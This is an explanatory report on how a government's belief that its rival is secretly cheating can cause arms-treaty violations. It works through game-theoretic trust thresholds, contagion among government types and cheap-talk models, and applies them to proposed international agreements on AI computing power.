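# Belief that the rival is already cheating as a cause of treaty violation

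## Treaties, cheating and suspicion

An arms treaty can fail even when every government that signed it would rather keep it. Suppose two governments both want neither to have a certain weapon, but each would rather have it than be the only one without it. If each comes to think the other is secretly building the weapon, each has a reason to build it too. Both then break the treaty, which makes their initially false suspicions true.

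The more familiar explanation of treaty-breaking is that a state cheats because it expects to end up stronger than a rival that keeps its word. Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this explanation mathematically in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In the main version of their model, one state can pay to invest in weapons in each period, with some chance of success, and the other receives a signal that may or may not reveal the investment. The first state keeps the deal as long as the reward it would lose by cheating, multiplied by the chance of losing it, is at least as large as the expected gain from the new weapons minus their cost.

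That calculation does not depend on whether the state tempted to cheat thinks its rival is honest. In the model, monitoring can also miss a violation but never raises a false alarm. Real intelligence services make both kinds of mistake, and a government that acts on a false alarm may break a treaty without having sought any advantage.

### What a treaty forbids, and how a state can break it unseen

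An arms treaty is an agreement between states to limit weapons. It may ban a whole class of weapon, cap the number each side holds, or forbid an activity such as testing. Treaties appeal to states partly because they can save money. Coe and Vaynman put military spending at about 2.2 percent of world output in 2016, and two rivals who both arm can end up no safer from each other than if neither had.

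Cheating here means secretly doing what a treaty in force forbids. Whatever the text leaves out stays lawful, including much that may alarm the other side. Hiding a weapon no treaty covers is lawful secrecy, building more of a permitted weapon is a lawful build-up, and leaving after giving notice is withdrawal. Wolfsthal (2020) points out that Russia has skirted or violated some agreements even when it could legally have withdrawn. Secret violation has an advantage over withdrawal, since the other side may go on complying.

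Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether the parties are keeping a treaty. The evidence may come from satellites, spies, inspectors or the parties' own declarations. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, verification serves to detect violations, deter them, and let parties demonstrate that they are complying. When a state might break a treaty because it suspects its rival of cheating, the rival's ability to prove its compliance matters at least as much as the threat of exposure.

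Secret programs are possible because verification is never complete. A government controls who enters its territory and buildings. Many forbidden activities also look like permitted ones. For example, a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines has much of the equipment it would need to grow them for weapons. Instruments have limits too. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Both figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

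Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why arms treaties are so rare, because a state could in principle settle all doubts by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. Their explanation is that an inspector who checks a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses. In their account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War of 1991 because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow it, not because it had something to hide.

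Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that parties could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate with verification, as happens in efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The presumption is reasonable, and it gives a guilty state less to gain from refusing. But a state with other secrets to protect will sometimes refuse too, and outsiders cannot easily tell it from a guilty one. Inspections in Iraq never reassured the world that its weapons programs had ended, and Coe and Vaynman count this failure among the contributors to the 2003 war.

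### Four beliefs about a rival

Officials who say they do not trust a rival may mean quite different things. Suppose two invented states, Aren and Boria, have signed a treaty that bans nerve gas but allows pesticide factories.

A government may violate a treaty because it believes its rival is already cheating. If Aren's intelligence service tells the cabinet that workers at a closed plant in Boria are filling shells with nerve gas, and the cabinet believes the report, it will think that Aren alone is keeping the ban and that every month of compliance leaves the country more exposed.

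*The rival will cheat later.* Aren's cabinet accepts that Boria has no gas today but expects a general who despises the treaty to take power there within two years. Aren still has time to press for better inspections, stock up on gas masks or wait to see whether the general succeeds.

*The rival is ahead by lawful means.* Boria has legally built a pesticide industry three times the size of Aren's and could convert it to nerve gas within weeks. Aren's real complaint is about the terms of the treaty, which it should perhaps not have signed. The "missile gap" was a belief of this kind. In the late 1950s, Americans feared that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles, which no treaty then limited.

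*The treaty will collapse anyway.* Nobody in Aren thinks Boria is cheating or wants to cheat. But Boria's parliament looks likely to vote for withdrawal in the spring, and some of Aren's generals want to start work in secret now so they won't be starting from nothing if it does. The generals are predicting how long the treaty will last, and they could be right even if both sides had complied fully.

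This report is about the belief that the rival is cheating now. Suspicion here means the probability that a government gives to that belief. A minister may think there is one chance in ten that Boria's plant makes gas, or nine in ten. The four beliefs tend to occur together, because an official who is sure that Boria is cheating today will usually expect it to cheat next year and will not expect the treaty to last long. They are still worth separating, because different evidence bears on each. If inspectors enter the closed plant and find only pesticide, they have refuted that report of present cheating, but they have learned almost nothing about the general. The size of Boria's chemical industry and the mood of its parliament have not changed either.

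### Cause, support or excuse

When a state breaks a treaty and its leaders say the other side was cheating, that belief may still have had little to do with the violation. Such a belief can play three different roles.

A government's belief that its rival is already cheating may have caused its decision to violate a treaty. For example, Aren's cabinet might order nerve gas because it thinks Boria has some, when it would otherwise have kept the treaty. The belief may instead have helped to sustain a violation that began for other reasons. Perhaps Aren's army wanted the gas for a war with a third country, and when the finance minister proposes closing the program ten years later, officials defeat the proposal by claiming that Boria has one too. Or the belief may be a public excuse that Aren's leaders offer only after they are caught, when they never thought Boria was cheating or never cared.

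A government can start a forbidden program because it sincerely but wrongly fears that its rival is cheating. It can also cite a rival's real violation as an excuse when that violation played no part in its decision. Whether the rival actually cheated therefore doesn't settle whether belief in its cheating caused the government to break the treaty.

Four kinds of evidence help to tell the roles apart, though none is conclusive alone. Dates are the simplest. If Aren's cabinet approved the program in March and first heard of Boria's supposed gas in September, the belief cannot have started the program, although it may have kept it going. If the cabinet heard of the gas first, that is weaker evidence that the belief caused the program, because intelligence reports sometimes appear just when a program's supporters need them.

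A historian also has to ask who held the belief, because it can have caused a decision only if the people who made that decision held it. Scientists inside a secret program often know only what their superiors tell them, and a superior who wants them to work hard has good reason to say that the enemy has a similar program. Their later testimony can be honest and still explain only why they worked hard, not why the leaders gave the order. Historians still face this problem with the Soviet biological weapons program, which Moscow ran in secret under a treaty that banned such weapons.

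Internal documents can reveal more about whether fear of Boria drove the decision. If it did, the minutes should show ministers asking for intelligence on Boria's plant, arguing about it, and perhaps planning their own program to match what they thought was there. If the charge of cheating appears in speeches but never in minutes, or if Aren's own analysts had told the cabinet that Boria was complying, it looks like an excuse. Even secret papers can mislead, because a ministry that wants money may exaggerate the threat to its own treasury as readily as to the public.

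The remaining evidence is what the government did after someone refuted the belief. Suppose Aren's leaders learn, and accept, that Boria never had any gas. If they then shut down their program, fear of Boria was very probably what had kept it alive, and may well have started it. If they continue, something other than fear was sustaining the program by that time, but fear may still have started it. By then the program has its own staff, budgets and patrons, and dismantling it may expose the old violation. The test also fails if the leaders did not believe the refutation, which is often the case with deeply suspicious leaders.

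### Agreements on computing power

The same questions would arise under a treaty on artificial intelligence. A compute agreement limits or monitors its parties' AI chips, data centers or training runs. A training run is the long computation developers use to produce a model from data, and its size is usually expressed in FLOP, the number of elementary arithmetic operations it takes. Many proposals set a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes as the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. Everything above the threshold then needs monitoring.

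Proposals differ a great deal in how much they would restrict. Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would each declare very large training runs in advance and submit them to monitoring. Development could continue, but each country would have warning of the other's runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping progress toward AI that far exceeds human ability. Its draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the permitted maximum. The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI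 chip, and 16 of those chips cost around $500,000 in 2025.

Such proposals usually focus on chips and data centers because the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are hard to control. Anyone can copy them and send them across a border in seconds. Chips are physical objects that a state can count and withhold, and according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, advanced AI requires them. Large numbers of chips fill buildings that use a great deal of power. Few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and that the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits.

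A party could still run a covert project, meaning AI development that it hides from the others in breach of the agreement. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared computing is what its owner says it is, and that nobody is using undeclared computing. They would start the search for undeclared chips without knowing who owns many of the chips that exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

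A compute agreement could also make cheating hard to tell from a lawful lead, because models improve through better algorithms as well as more computing. If a rival released a surprisingly strong model, its engineers might have found a better method within the limits, or they might have trained it in a hidden data center, and the two could look much alike from outside. Scher and colleagues would restrict some research as well as computing, partly to stop algorithmic progress. More of the possible explanations for a strong model would then be violations, but research is harder to observe than a data center. Scher and colleagues expect every party to want assurance that the others have no secret projects, and Baker and colleagues doubt that states will limit their own AI unless they can trust others to do the same.

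As of early December 2026, no compute agreement is in force. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) placed international proposals at the conceptual or early negotiating stage, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for theirs does not yet exist. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that when the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control. According to the US Treasury secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, but this rule does not limit chips or training. The AI dialogue that the American and Chinese governments agreed on in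 September has no means of verification or enforcement, and Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, does not class it as arms control. Claims about how suspicion would work under a compute agreement are therefore inferences from theory, older treaties and the two governments' current behavior. For now, if either government hides an AI project from the other, the secrecy is lawful because there is no such agreement to break.

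## When doubt about a rival makes cheating the better choice

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is a way to work out how much suspicion a treaty can survive. In the example of Aren and Boria, the two invented states that signed a ban on nerve gas, each state can comply or secretly make the gas, and must choose without seeing what the other has done.

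### The assurance game

Aren can end up in four situations. Game theorists give each a payoff, a number that measures how much Aren's government values it. R is Aren's payoff when both states comply, T when Aren alone cheats, S when Aren alone complies, and P when both cheat. The numbers here are invented.

| | Boria complies | Boria cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Aren complies | R = 10 | S = −10 |
| Aren cheats | T = 6 | P = 2 |

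Aren likes it best when neither state has gas. If it cheats while Boria complies, it gains a weapon but has to pay for the plant and risks Boria finding out, so T is lower than R. If Boria already has gas, Aren would rather have some too, so P is higher than S. When both states' payoffs follow this pattern, they are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to comply if the other complies and to cheat if the other cheats.

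If T rises from 6 to 12 for both states, they are in a prisoner's dilemma instead. Aren now does better by cheating whether Boria is honest or not, so its opinion of Boria no longer affects its choice, and proof that Boria was complying would not save the treaty. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes the difference as one of motive, since a state in a prisoner's dilemma has offensive as well as defensive reasons to defect. He adds that a prisoner's dilemma repeated between the same states, with no known end, can be analyzed much like an assurance game, because each state would give up its power to defect if the others gave up theirs. Treaties usually run for years, so suspicion may matter even between states that would cheat if they met only once.

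The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). Rousseau wrote that early humans hunting a deer together each understood that they should keep their posts, but a man who saw a hare run past went after it and cared little that his companions lost their prey. Rousseau's hunters leave because they cannot think ahead, even to the next day. In Jervis's version, the problem is distrust. His hunters all prefer stag to rabbit, but one may still leave his post because he fears that another hunter does not understand the situation, cannot resist a rabbit, or has doubts about a third hunter.

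### The trust threshold

How much distrust does it take? Let q be Aren's suspicion, the probability it gives to Boria's already cheating. If Aren complies, it receives R with probability 1 − q and S with probability q. If it cheats, it receives T or P with the same probabilities. Its average, or expected, payoffs are therefore:

- complying: (1 − q)R + qS
- cheating: (1 − q)T + qP

Aren does better by complying when the first sum is larger than the second. Putting the terms in 1 − q on one side and the terms in q on the other gives:

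(1 − q)(R − T) > q(P − S)

R − T is what Aren loses by cheating on a rival that was honest all along. P − S is what it loses by complying while the rival cheats. Each loss counts in proportion to its probability. Multiplying out and solving for q gives the trust threshold, q*:

q < q* = (R − T) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

With the payoffs in the table, R − T is 4 and P − S is 12, so q* is 4/(4 + 12), or 25 percent. At a suspicion of 20 percent, Aren expects a payoff of 6 from complying and 5.2 from cheating, so it keeps the treaty. At 30 percent, it expects 4 from complying and 4.8 from cheating, so it starts building gas.

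Schelling (1980) gives an equivalent version of this formula in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. His version, in a footnote on surprise attack, compares the loss from attacking by mistake with the loss from mistakenly holding back. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, worked out a similar threshold for a Soviet decision to launch a nuclear war and called it the "critical risk". He assumed that striking first would bring the Soviet Union the same result whether or not the United States had been about to strike. In the notation used here, T then equals P, and the threshold simplifies to (R − T) / (R − S).

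Now suppose that complying alone would mean permanent defeat for Aren, and set S at −100. P − S becomes 102, and q* falls to 4/106, or about 3.8 percent. Boria's factories and intentions are the same, as are the reports from Aren's spies. Only Aren's loss from wrongly trusting Boria has changed. A government with a suspicion of 5 percent, which thinks its rival is almost certainly honest, would now expect 4.5 from complying and 5.8 from cheating. This makes it harder for historians to identify violations caused by suspicion, because the minutes may record only ministers who could not rule out that the rival was cheating, and no one who was convinced of it.

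Jervis thinks that the fear of being exploited (a very low S) drives states into this kind of conflict more than anything else does. He observes that a hunter who will starve if he eats nothing today is likely to chase the rabbit, even if he loves venison and trusts his companions. A state that can withstand being cheated can wait for better evidence. He cites the American argument over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb, much of which was about S. Opponents of a crash program believed the country had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was nearly certain if the Soviets got the bomb first.

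Jervis's diagrams only rank the four outcomes from best to worst, so they cannot show how fragile a treaty is. Complying alone is the worst outcome for Aren whether S is −10 or −100, yet the treaty can survive more than six times as much suspicion when S is −10. The temptation to cheat also matters, even when it is too weak to cause cheating by itself. If T rises from 6 to 9 while S stays at −10, Aren still prefers mutual compliance, but its threshold drops from 25 to about 8 percent.

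A state can also lower its rival's threshold without meaning to. Ellsberg considered a proposal to deter the Soviet Union by placing unprotected missiles in Europe. Soviet forces could easily destroy these missiles in a surprise attack, so the missiles would do little to discourage a Soviet first strike. But they would make an American first strike much more damaging, so waiting would become more dangerous for the Soviet Union, and a weaker suspicion of American plans would be enough to make it attack. In the same way, if Boria lawfully acquires bombers that could carry gas to Aren's cities, Aren has more to lose by complying alone and will tolerate less doubt about Boria's factories.

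### How suspicion makes itself true

Suppose Aren and Boria have both complied so far, but each thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other is cheating. Each expects a payoff of 4 from complying and 4.8 from cheating, so both make gas. Each ends up with 2, when both could have had 10 by complying. Their suspicions are now correct, so an inspector who visited a year later would find gas in both countries, and both governments would probably feel justified.

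Both states can end up cheating even if only one is suspicious enough to cheat at first. If Boria's suspicion is only 5 percent but it learns that Aren's is 30 percent, it can work out that Aren is about to cheat. Its own suspicion then jumps to near certainty, and it cheats as well, because a payoff of 2 is better than −10. Schelling found the same pattern in his model of surprise attack, where each player has a fixed and publicly known chance of attacking for no good reason. In one example, the chance is 80 percent for one player and 20 percent for the other. The less erratic player strikes in self-defense, the more erratic one foresees this, and both attack. If both chances are below the threshold, neither player chooses to attack.

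This makes it risky for a government to voice its doubts. Jervis points out that a hunter who says he suspects the others gives them reason to fear that he will leave. That fear makes them more likely to leave, which in turn makes it more rational for him to leave. A minister from Aren who publicly accuses Boria may intend only to press for inspections, but Boria's cabinet will also take the accusation as a hint about what Aren is going to do.

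A rival can therefore be dangerous without being hostile. *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*, published by E-International Relations, quotes the political scientist Andrew Kydd, who defines trust as the belief that the other side is "willing to reciprocate cooperation". Trust in this sense concerns what the rival wants, while q concerns what the rival is doing. Aren may be sure that Boria would prefer a world without gas and still think it quite likely that Boria has started making some out of fear.

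### Why governments can't simply reassure each other

Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, call it a naive intuition that two governments that want the treaty to hold could just say so. The payoffs show that Boria wants Aren to comply whatever Boria itself is like. If Boria is complying, it receives 10 when Aren complies and −10 when Aren cheats. If Boria is already making gas out of fear, it receives 6 when Aren complies and 2 when Aren cheats. If Boria is an aggressor that would want gas under any circumstances, with T at 12, it has still more to gain from Aren staying unarmed. Boria will therefore send the message most likely to make Aren comply, which is that Boria is keeping the treaty and hopes Aren will do the same. Aren would hear this from an honest neighbor, a frightened one or an aggressor, so the message gives Aren no new information, and Aren's suspicion stays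 at 30 percent.

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) gives the example of the naval accord Britain signed in 1935, which limited the German fleet to 35 percent of Britain's. The British knew they could not easily judge Hitler's real strength, but they thought trusting him was worth the risk. Hitler signed treaties he had no intention of respecting, and a German leader who meant to keep the accord would have signed it too.

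Talk is more useful to governments that already know each other's preferences. Schelling notes that two players who could check each other's understanding might reach an informal agreement that neither had any reason to break. But he assumes that both already know how likely the other is to attack out of sheer preference, which suspicious governments do not know. Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can convey some information even without this knowledge if aggressors are rare enough, though it takes a less obvious arrangement than a simple exchange of promises.

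Actions can persuade a rival when promises do not, if they would harm a cheater more than an honest state. Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that states can reassure each other through costly signals if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. For example, Boria might open its closed plant to foreign chemists. The visit would reveal some trade secrets even if Boria were honest, but it would also reveal the gas if Boria were cheating. As with any inspection, though, an honest state may refuse in order to protect other secrets.

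### Misperception and reasonable fear

A government can be wrong about its rival without having reasoned badly. Suppose that of every ten states with Boria's record and a closed plant like Boria's, three are making gas. A cabinet that puts the chance that Boria is cheating at 30 percent has judged the evidence correctly, even if Boria is one of the honest seven. In that case, its rational suspicion leads to a violation that knowing the truth would have prevented. A biased cabinet's suspicion is higher or lower than the evidence supports, perhaps because it remembers alarming reports and forgets reassuring ones. Better analysts could correct the bias, but helping the rational cabinet would require new evidence or a way to make being wrong less dangerous.

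Jervis puts much of the blame on misperception. The security dilemma of his title is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. He argues that it affects leaders much more strongly when they do not understand it. They do not see that arms bought for defense may frighten others, and they assume the rival knows they mean no harm. When the rival objects or arms in turn, they take this as proof of aggression. During the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the treaty was aimed at it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues, apparently without considering that an innocent government might be afraid.

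Jervis also found a British army memorandum of 1903 on possible railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compares what would happen if Britain alone built one, if Russia alone did, and if both did, but leaves out the possibility that neither would. In the terms used above, the officers considered T, S and P but forgot R, so they had no reason not to build.

Other theorists have asked whether the spiral of fear needs any such mistake. Governments cannot see each other's preferences, so they do not know that the game is a stag hunt. If everyone did know, Baliga and Sjöström concede, it would be hard to see why rational governments could not restrain themselves. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, models an arms race between states that have no psychological bias but are unsure of each other's aims. A build-up still makes the other side more fearful, and this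 fear is rational because an aggressive state is more likely to build up arms than a peaceful one. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, also attribute some errors to missing information. For example, Sparta might have misread Athens because an Athenian commander acted more aggressively than the leaders in Athens wished.

In the 1950s, Schelling asked whether two rational players could fall victim to their expectations of each other. He imagined an armed householder who comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other will. If they are nervous, each one's fright increases the other's, and the danger grows. If they calculate calmly and know the basic risks, the danger does not grow in this way. Either the initial risk is high enough to make someone shoot,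 or nobody has a reason to. But Schelling found that calm players can also increase the danger if they depend on imperfect warnings. A radar crew may mistake a seagull for a bomber, or the reverse. As the danger of attack grows, a sensible commander will usually order the crew to act on weaker evidence. This makes a mistaken attack more likely, which gives the other side good reason to lower its own standard of evidence.

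The trust threshold doesn't assume bias either. A government can cross it with accurate estimates of q and of what it stands to lose, so this kind of violation doesn't require misperception. Misperception can easily contribute, though, by inflating q or making S look worse than it is. It is much harder to say how often violations have happened with and without it. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a long dispute between scholars who think states must assume the worst about each other and scholars who think peaceful states should always be able to find a convincing signal. They also note that there is little empirical work on when peaceful states manage to build trust.

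Leaders can also overcorrect for misperception. Jervis thinks that the British, partly because of their views on how the First World War began, were too ready to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. In a 2005 book Kydd concluded that spirals between two states that both want only security are possible but much rarer than spirals in which at least one side is expansionist. If he is right, a government in a spiral should take seriously the possibility that its suspicion is correct.

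## How a small chance of a hostile rival can spread into general defection

In Baliga and Sjöström's model in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, almost every government would rather stay unarmed as long as its rival does, but all of them may arm because a few aggressive ones would do so in any case. Their later article, *The Hobbesian Trap*, presents a version of the model with simpler arithmetic.

### Hawks, doves and the governments in between

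In Baliga and Sjöström's model, two governments each decide once whether to arm, without seeing the other's choice. If a treaty bans the weapon, arming is cheating. The treaty doesn't change the payoffs, because no world court exists to enforce it, so Baliga and Sjöström treat it as mere talk.

A government that arms pays a cost, c. If it arms alone, it also gains μ (the Greek letter mu), the value of having better weapons than its rival. If it stays unarmed while the rival arms, it loses d. Aren's payoffs are:

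| | Boria stays unarmed | Boria arms |
|---|---|---|
| Aren stays unarmed | 0 | −d |
| Aren arms | μ − c | −c |

The cost c includes more than money. It is low for a leader who enjoys the prestige of new weapons or can please a powerful constituency by building them, and high for one who would rather spend the money on relieving poverty. Each government knows its own c but not its rival's. Aren knows only that Boria's c is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, c-max.

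A government with c below μ is a hawk and arms whatever it expects its rival to do. A government with c above d is a dove and stays unarmed even against an armed rival. Governments with c between μ and d are coordination types, and they are in an assurance game.

### How the fear spreads

If c-max is 10, μ is 1 and d is 9, one government in ten is a hawk, one in ten is a dove, and the other eight would keep the peace with a rival they trusted.

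Suppose arming costs Aren 1.5. If Aren were sure that Boria would stay unarmed, it would stay unarmed too, because arming alone would bring it 1 − 1.5, or −0.5. But there is a 10 percent chance that Boria is a hawk. Aren's expected loss is therefore 0.9 if it stays unarmed and 0.6 if it arms (the cost of 1.5 minus a 90 percent chance of gaining 1). So Aren arms, as does every other government whose cost of arming is below 1.8.

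Boria can work this out too. It now has to reckon with an 18 percent chance that Aren will arm, and at that level of suspicion every government with a cost below 2.44 prefers to arm. In general, if all governments with costs below x arm, then a government prefers to arm when its own cost is below

μ + (x / c-max)(d − μ)

which is 1 + 0.8x in this example. Starting with the hawks, the cutoff rises from 1 to 1.8, 2.44, 2.95 and 3.36, and it approaches 5, where the rule gives back the number put into it. Half of all governments arm, although only a tenth are hawks. These are steps in reasoning. Nobody has to test a weapon or make a threat between one step and the next.

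The final cutoff is

x = μ · c-max / (c-max − (d − μ))

as long as d is below c-max. If d is only 6, x is 2, and 20 percent of governments arm. When d is 9, 50 percent do. Once d exceeds 10, no government is a dove and everyone arms. With d at 11, for instance, the rule becomes 1 + x, so the cutoff climbs from 1 to 2 to 3 and does not stop until it reaches 10.

Hawks can be much rarer than this. If μ is 0.1 and d stays at 11, only one government in a hundred is a hawk, yet the cutoff still reaches 10 after 27 steps. When d is 9, the same rare hawks lead only 9 percent of governments to arm, because governments are less afraid of a rival that might be a dove.

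In this model, the trust threshold of a coordination type is (c − μ)/(d − μ). If μ is 1 and d is 11, a government whose cost c is 6 will tolerate up to a 50 percent chance that its rival will arm, so the 10 percent chance of facing a hawk would not be enough on its own to make it arm. It arms because it expects slightly more nervous governments to arm, and they arm because they expect even more nervous ones to.

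### What the contagion depends on

The fear can spread only if each government has slightly more nervous ones to fear. In Kydd's 1997 model of the spiral, states are either greedy or peaceful, so a peaceful state has no reason to arm if greedy ones are rare enough. Baliga and Sjöström state the requirement as a "multiplier condition": for every cost c, the share of governments with costs below c, multiplied by d, must be at least c. Suppose instead that 5 percent of governments are hawks and all the others have costs between 5 and 7. With μ at 1 and d at 11, a 5 percent suspicion that the rival is a hawk would tempt only governments with costs below 1.5 to arm. No government except the hawks has costs that low, so the fear does not spread.

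Defection also spreads this way only if each government is unsure of the other's cost. In the example where everyone arms, if Boria's cost were publicly known to be 2 or more, Boria could stay unarmed, and so could every government in Aren's position except a hawk. A government that could prove it had little desire for the weapon might therefore calm both sides, even if its rival's wishes stayed unknown.

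Another assumption is that the two governments' costs are independent. If both depended on something the governments shared, such as the price of a raw material, Aren's eagerness to arm would be evidence about Boria's. Baliga and Sjöström defend the assumption by arguing that much of the cost comes from a particular leader's ambitions and constituents. They expect the result to hold despite some shared influence, as long as the governments still differ enough.

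The assumption that d is larger than μ matters more, because it gives each side a reason to arm if the other does. If μ were larger, the game would resemble chicken, in which each driver swerves if he expects the other to keep going. A greedy government might then hold back for fear that its rival had already armed, and Baliga and Sjöström note that uncertainty can promote peace in such cases. The contagion is therefore a danger mainly with weapons that would be disastrous to lack against an armed rival, and less so with weapons that governments want mainly for the chance to be the only side that has them.

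### How costless talk can stop it

A plain promise of peace carries no information, because every kind of government would make it. Having the more aggressive half say "Hawk" and the rest say "Dove" does not solve this. A government that said "Hawk" would frighten its rival into arming, so the aggressive ones would also rather say "Dove". Baliga and Sjöström prove that under the multiplier condition any such two-way division still ends in an arms race.

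They found an arrangement that works by dividing governments into three groups. The "very tough" have the lowest costs and include all the hawks. The "peaceable" have the highest costs. Both of these groups say "Dove", and only the "fairly tough" governments between them say "Hawk". The two sides speak at the same moment and then act as follows:

| | Boria says "Hawk" | Boria says "Dove" |
|---|---|---|
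| Aren says "Hawk" | Neither arms | Both arm |
| Aren says "Dove" | Both arm | The very tough arm; the peaceable do not |

When two governments both say "Hawk", they leave each other in peace. Real hawks never say it, so each government can tell that the other would stay unarmed against an unarmed rival.

A fairly tough government badly wants to know what its rival will do, so it says "Hawk", after which it always ends up matching the rival's choice. Saying "Dove" would be worse, because the government would have to either stay unarmed and risk facing a very tough rival, or arm against everyone and pay for weapons it might not have needed. A very tough government plans to arm anyway, so it gains little from knowing its rival's choice and prefers to keep the rival unarmed. A peaceable government finds weapons so costly that it would rather stay unarmed and accept the risk.

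Two equations fix the borders between the groups. Let v be the share of governments that are very tough and w the share that are fairly tough. A government on the lower border, with cost c-low, must find "Hawk" exactly as good as saying "Dove" and arming regardless. "Hawk" saves it the cost of weapons when the rival also says "Hawk", while the false "Dove" earns it μ when the rival is peaceable, so

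w · c-low = (1 − v − w) · μ

On the upper border, at c-high, a government must be indifferent between "Hawk" and an honest "Dove":

(1 − 2w) · c-high = v · d

When one government in a hundred is a hawk and everyone would arm without talk (c-max 10, μ 0.1, d 11), c-low is about 2.0 and c-high about 2.38. This makes 20 percent of governments very tough, 4 percent fairly tough and 76 percent peaceable. After both sides have said "Dove", each peaceable government thinks there is a 21 percent chance that its rival will arm. That chance would lead governments with costs up to 2.36 to arm too, but those with costs between 2.0 and 2.38 have already identified themselves by saying "Hawk". The peaceable governments have higher costs, so fear does not lead them to arm.

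In this example, talk reduces a given government's chance of arming from 100 percent to about 27 percent. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this chance falls toward zero as hawks become rarer, but with these numbers it is still nearly 4 percent when only one government in 10,000 is a hawk. The same messages can also support a worse outcome, in which the two sides stay at peace only about half the time, even when hawks are extremely rare.

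As μ grows, the arrangement breaks down. Falsely saying "Dove" becomes more profitable, because arming against a trusting rival brings a larger gain, and fairly tough governments no longer want to identify themselves. In the example, the two equations have no solution once hawks make up more than about 9.8 percent of governments. If hawks are common, nothing a rival says can persuade a coordination type to trust it. Even successful talk doesn't reveal which governments are hawks, since hawks say "Dove" and then arm against the peaceable governments that believed them. Peaceable governments accept this risk because an arms race would be certain without talk.

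Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of all three ways of talking. In 1912, Winston Churchill sincerely proposed a "naval holiday" to Germany, but Germany took a hawkish line and a battleship race followed. Hitler's naval accord with Britain was an insincere "Dove" message. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. These cases illustrate the strategies but do not test the model. In the model, a government that says "Hawk" gets peace only if its rival also says "Hawk".

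### When the rivals meet again

A government that decides only once need not worry about provoking retaliation. In Balsgaard's (2016) *Arms Races and War*, the two governments choose again each period, knowing what the other did in the last one. In the equilibrium he describes, both stay unarmed until one arms, after which every type except the doves arms for good. If governments value each period more than half as much as the one before, coordination types never arm first, and even some hawks hold back.

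His formula gives the following shares of governments that arm at the outset, with 10 percent hawks and each period worth nine-tenths of the one before:

| | One decision | Repeated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| d = 6 (40 percent doves) | 20 percent | 5 percent |
| d = 9 (10 percent doves) | 50 percent | 2 percent |

Repetition reduces arming in both rows, but it also reverses the effect of doves. More doves mean less fear and less arming when governments decide only once, but in repeated meetings they make a hawk more likely to escape punishment for arming, since doves never retaliate. Balsgaard concludes that a state should not make an unconditional promise to forgo nuclear weapons. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of doves, because d sets both their number and the harm from being unarmed.

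He also uses the model to explain why only nine states had nuclear weapons in 2015, although forecasters in the 1960s had expected 15 to 25 by the end of the 1970s. Other explanations also fit the low number, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. A greater problem in applying the model to arms treaties is its assumption that governments can see each other's past choices. Fear of retaliation restrains a hawk only if the victim will notice, and a government that cheats in secret hopes to go undetected.

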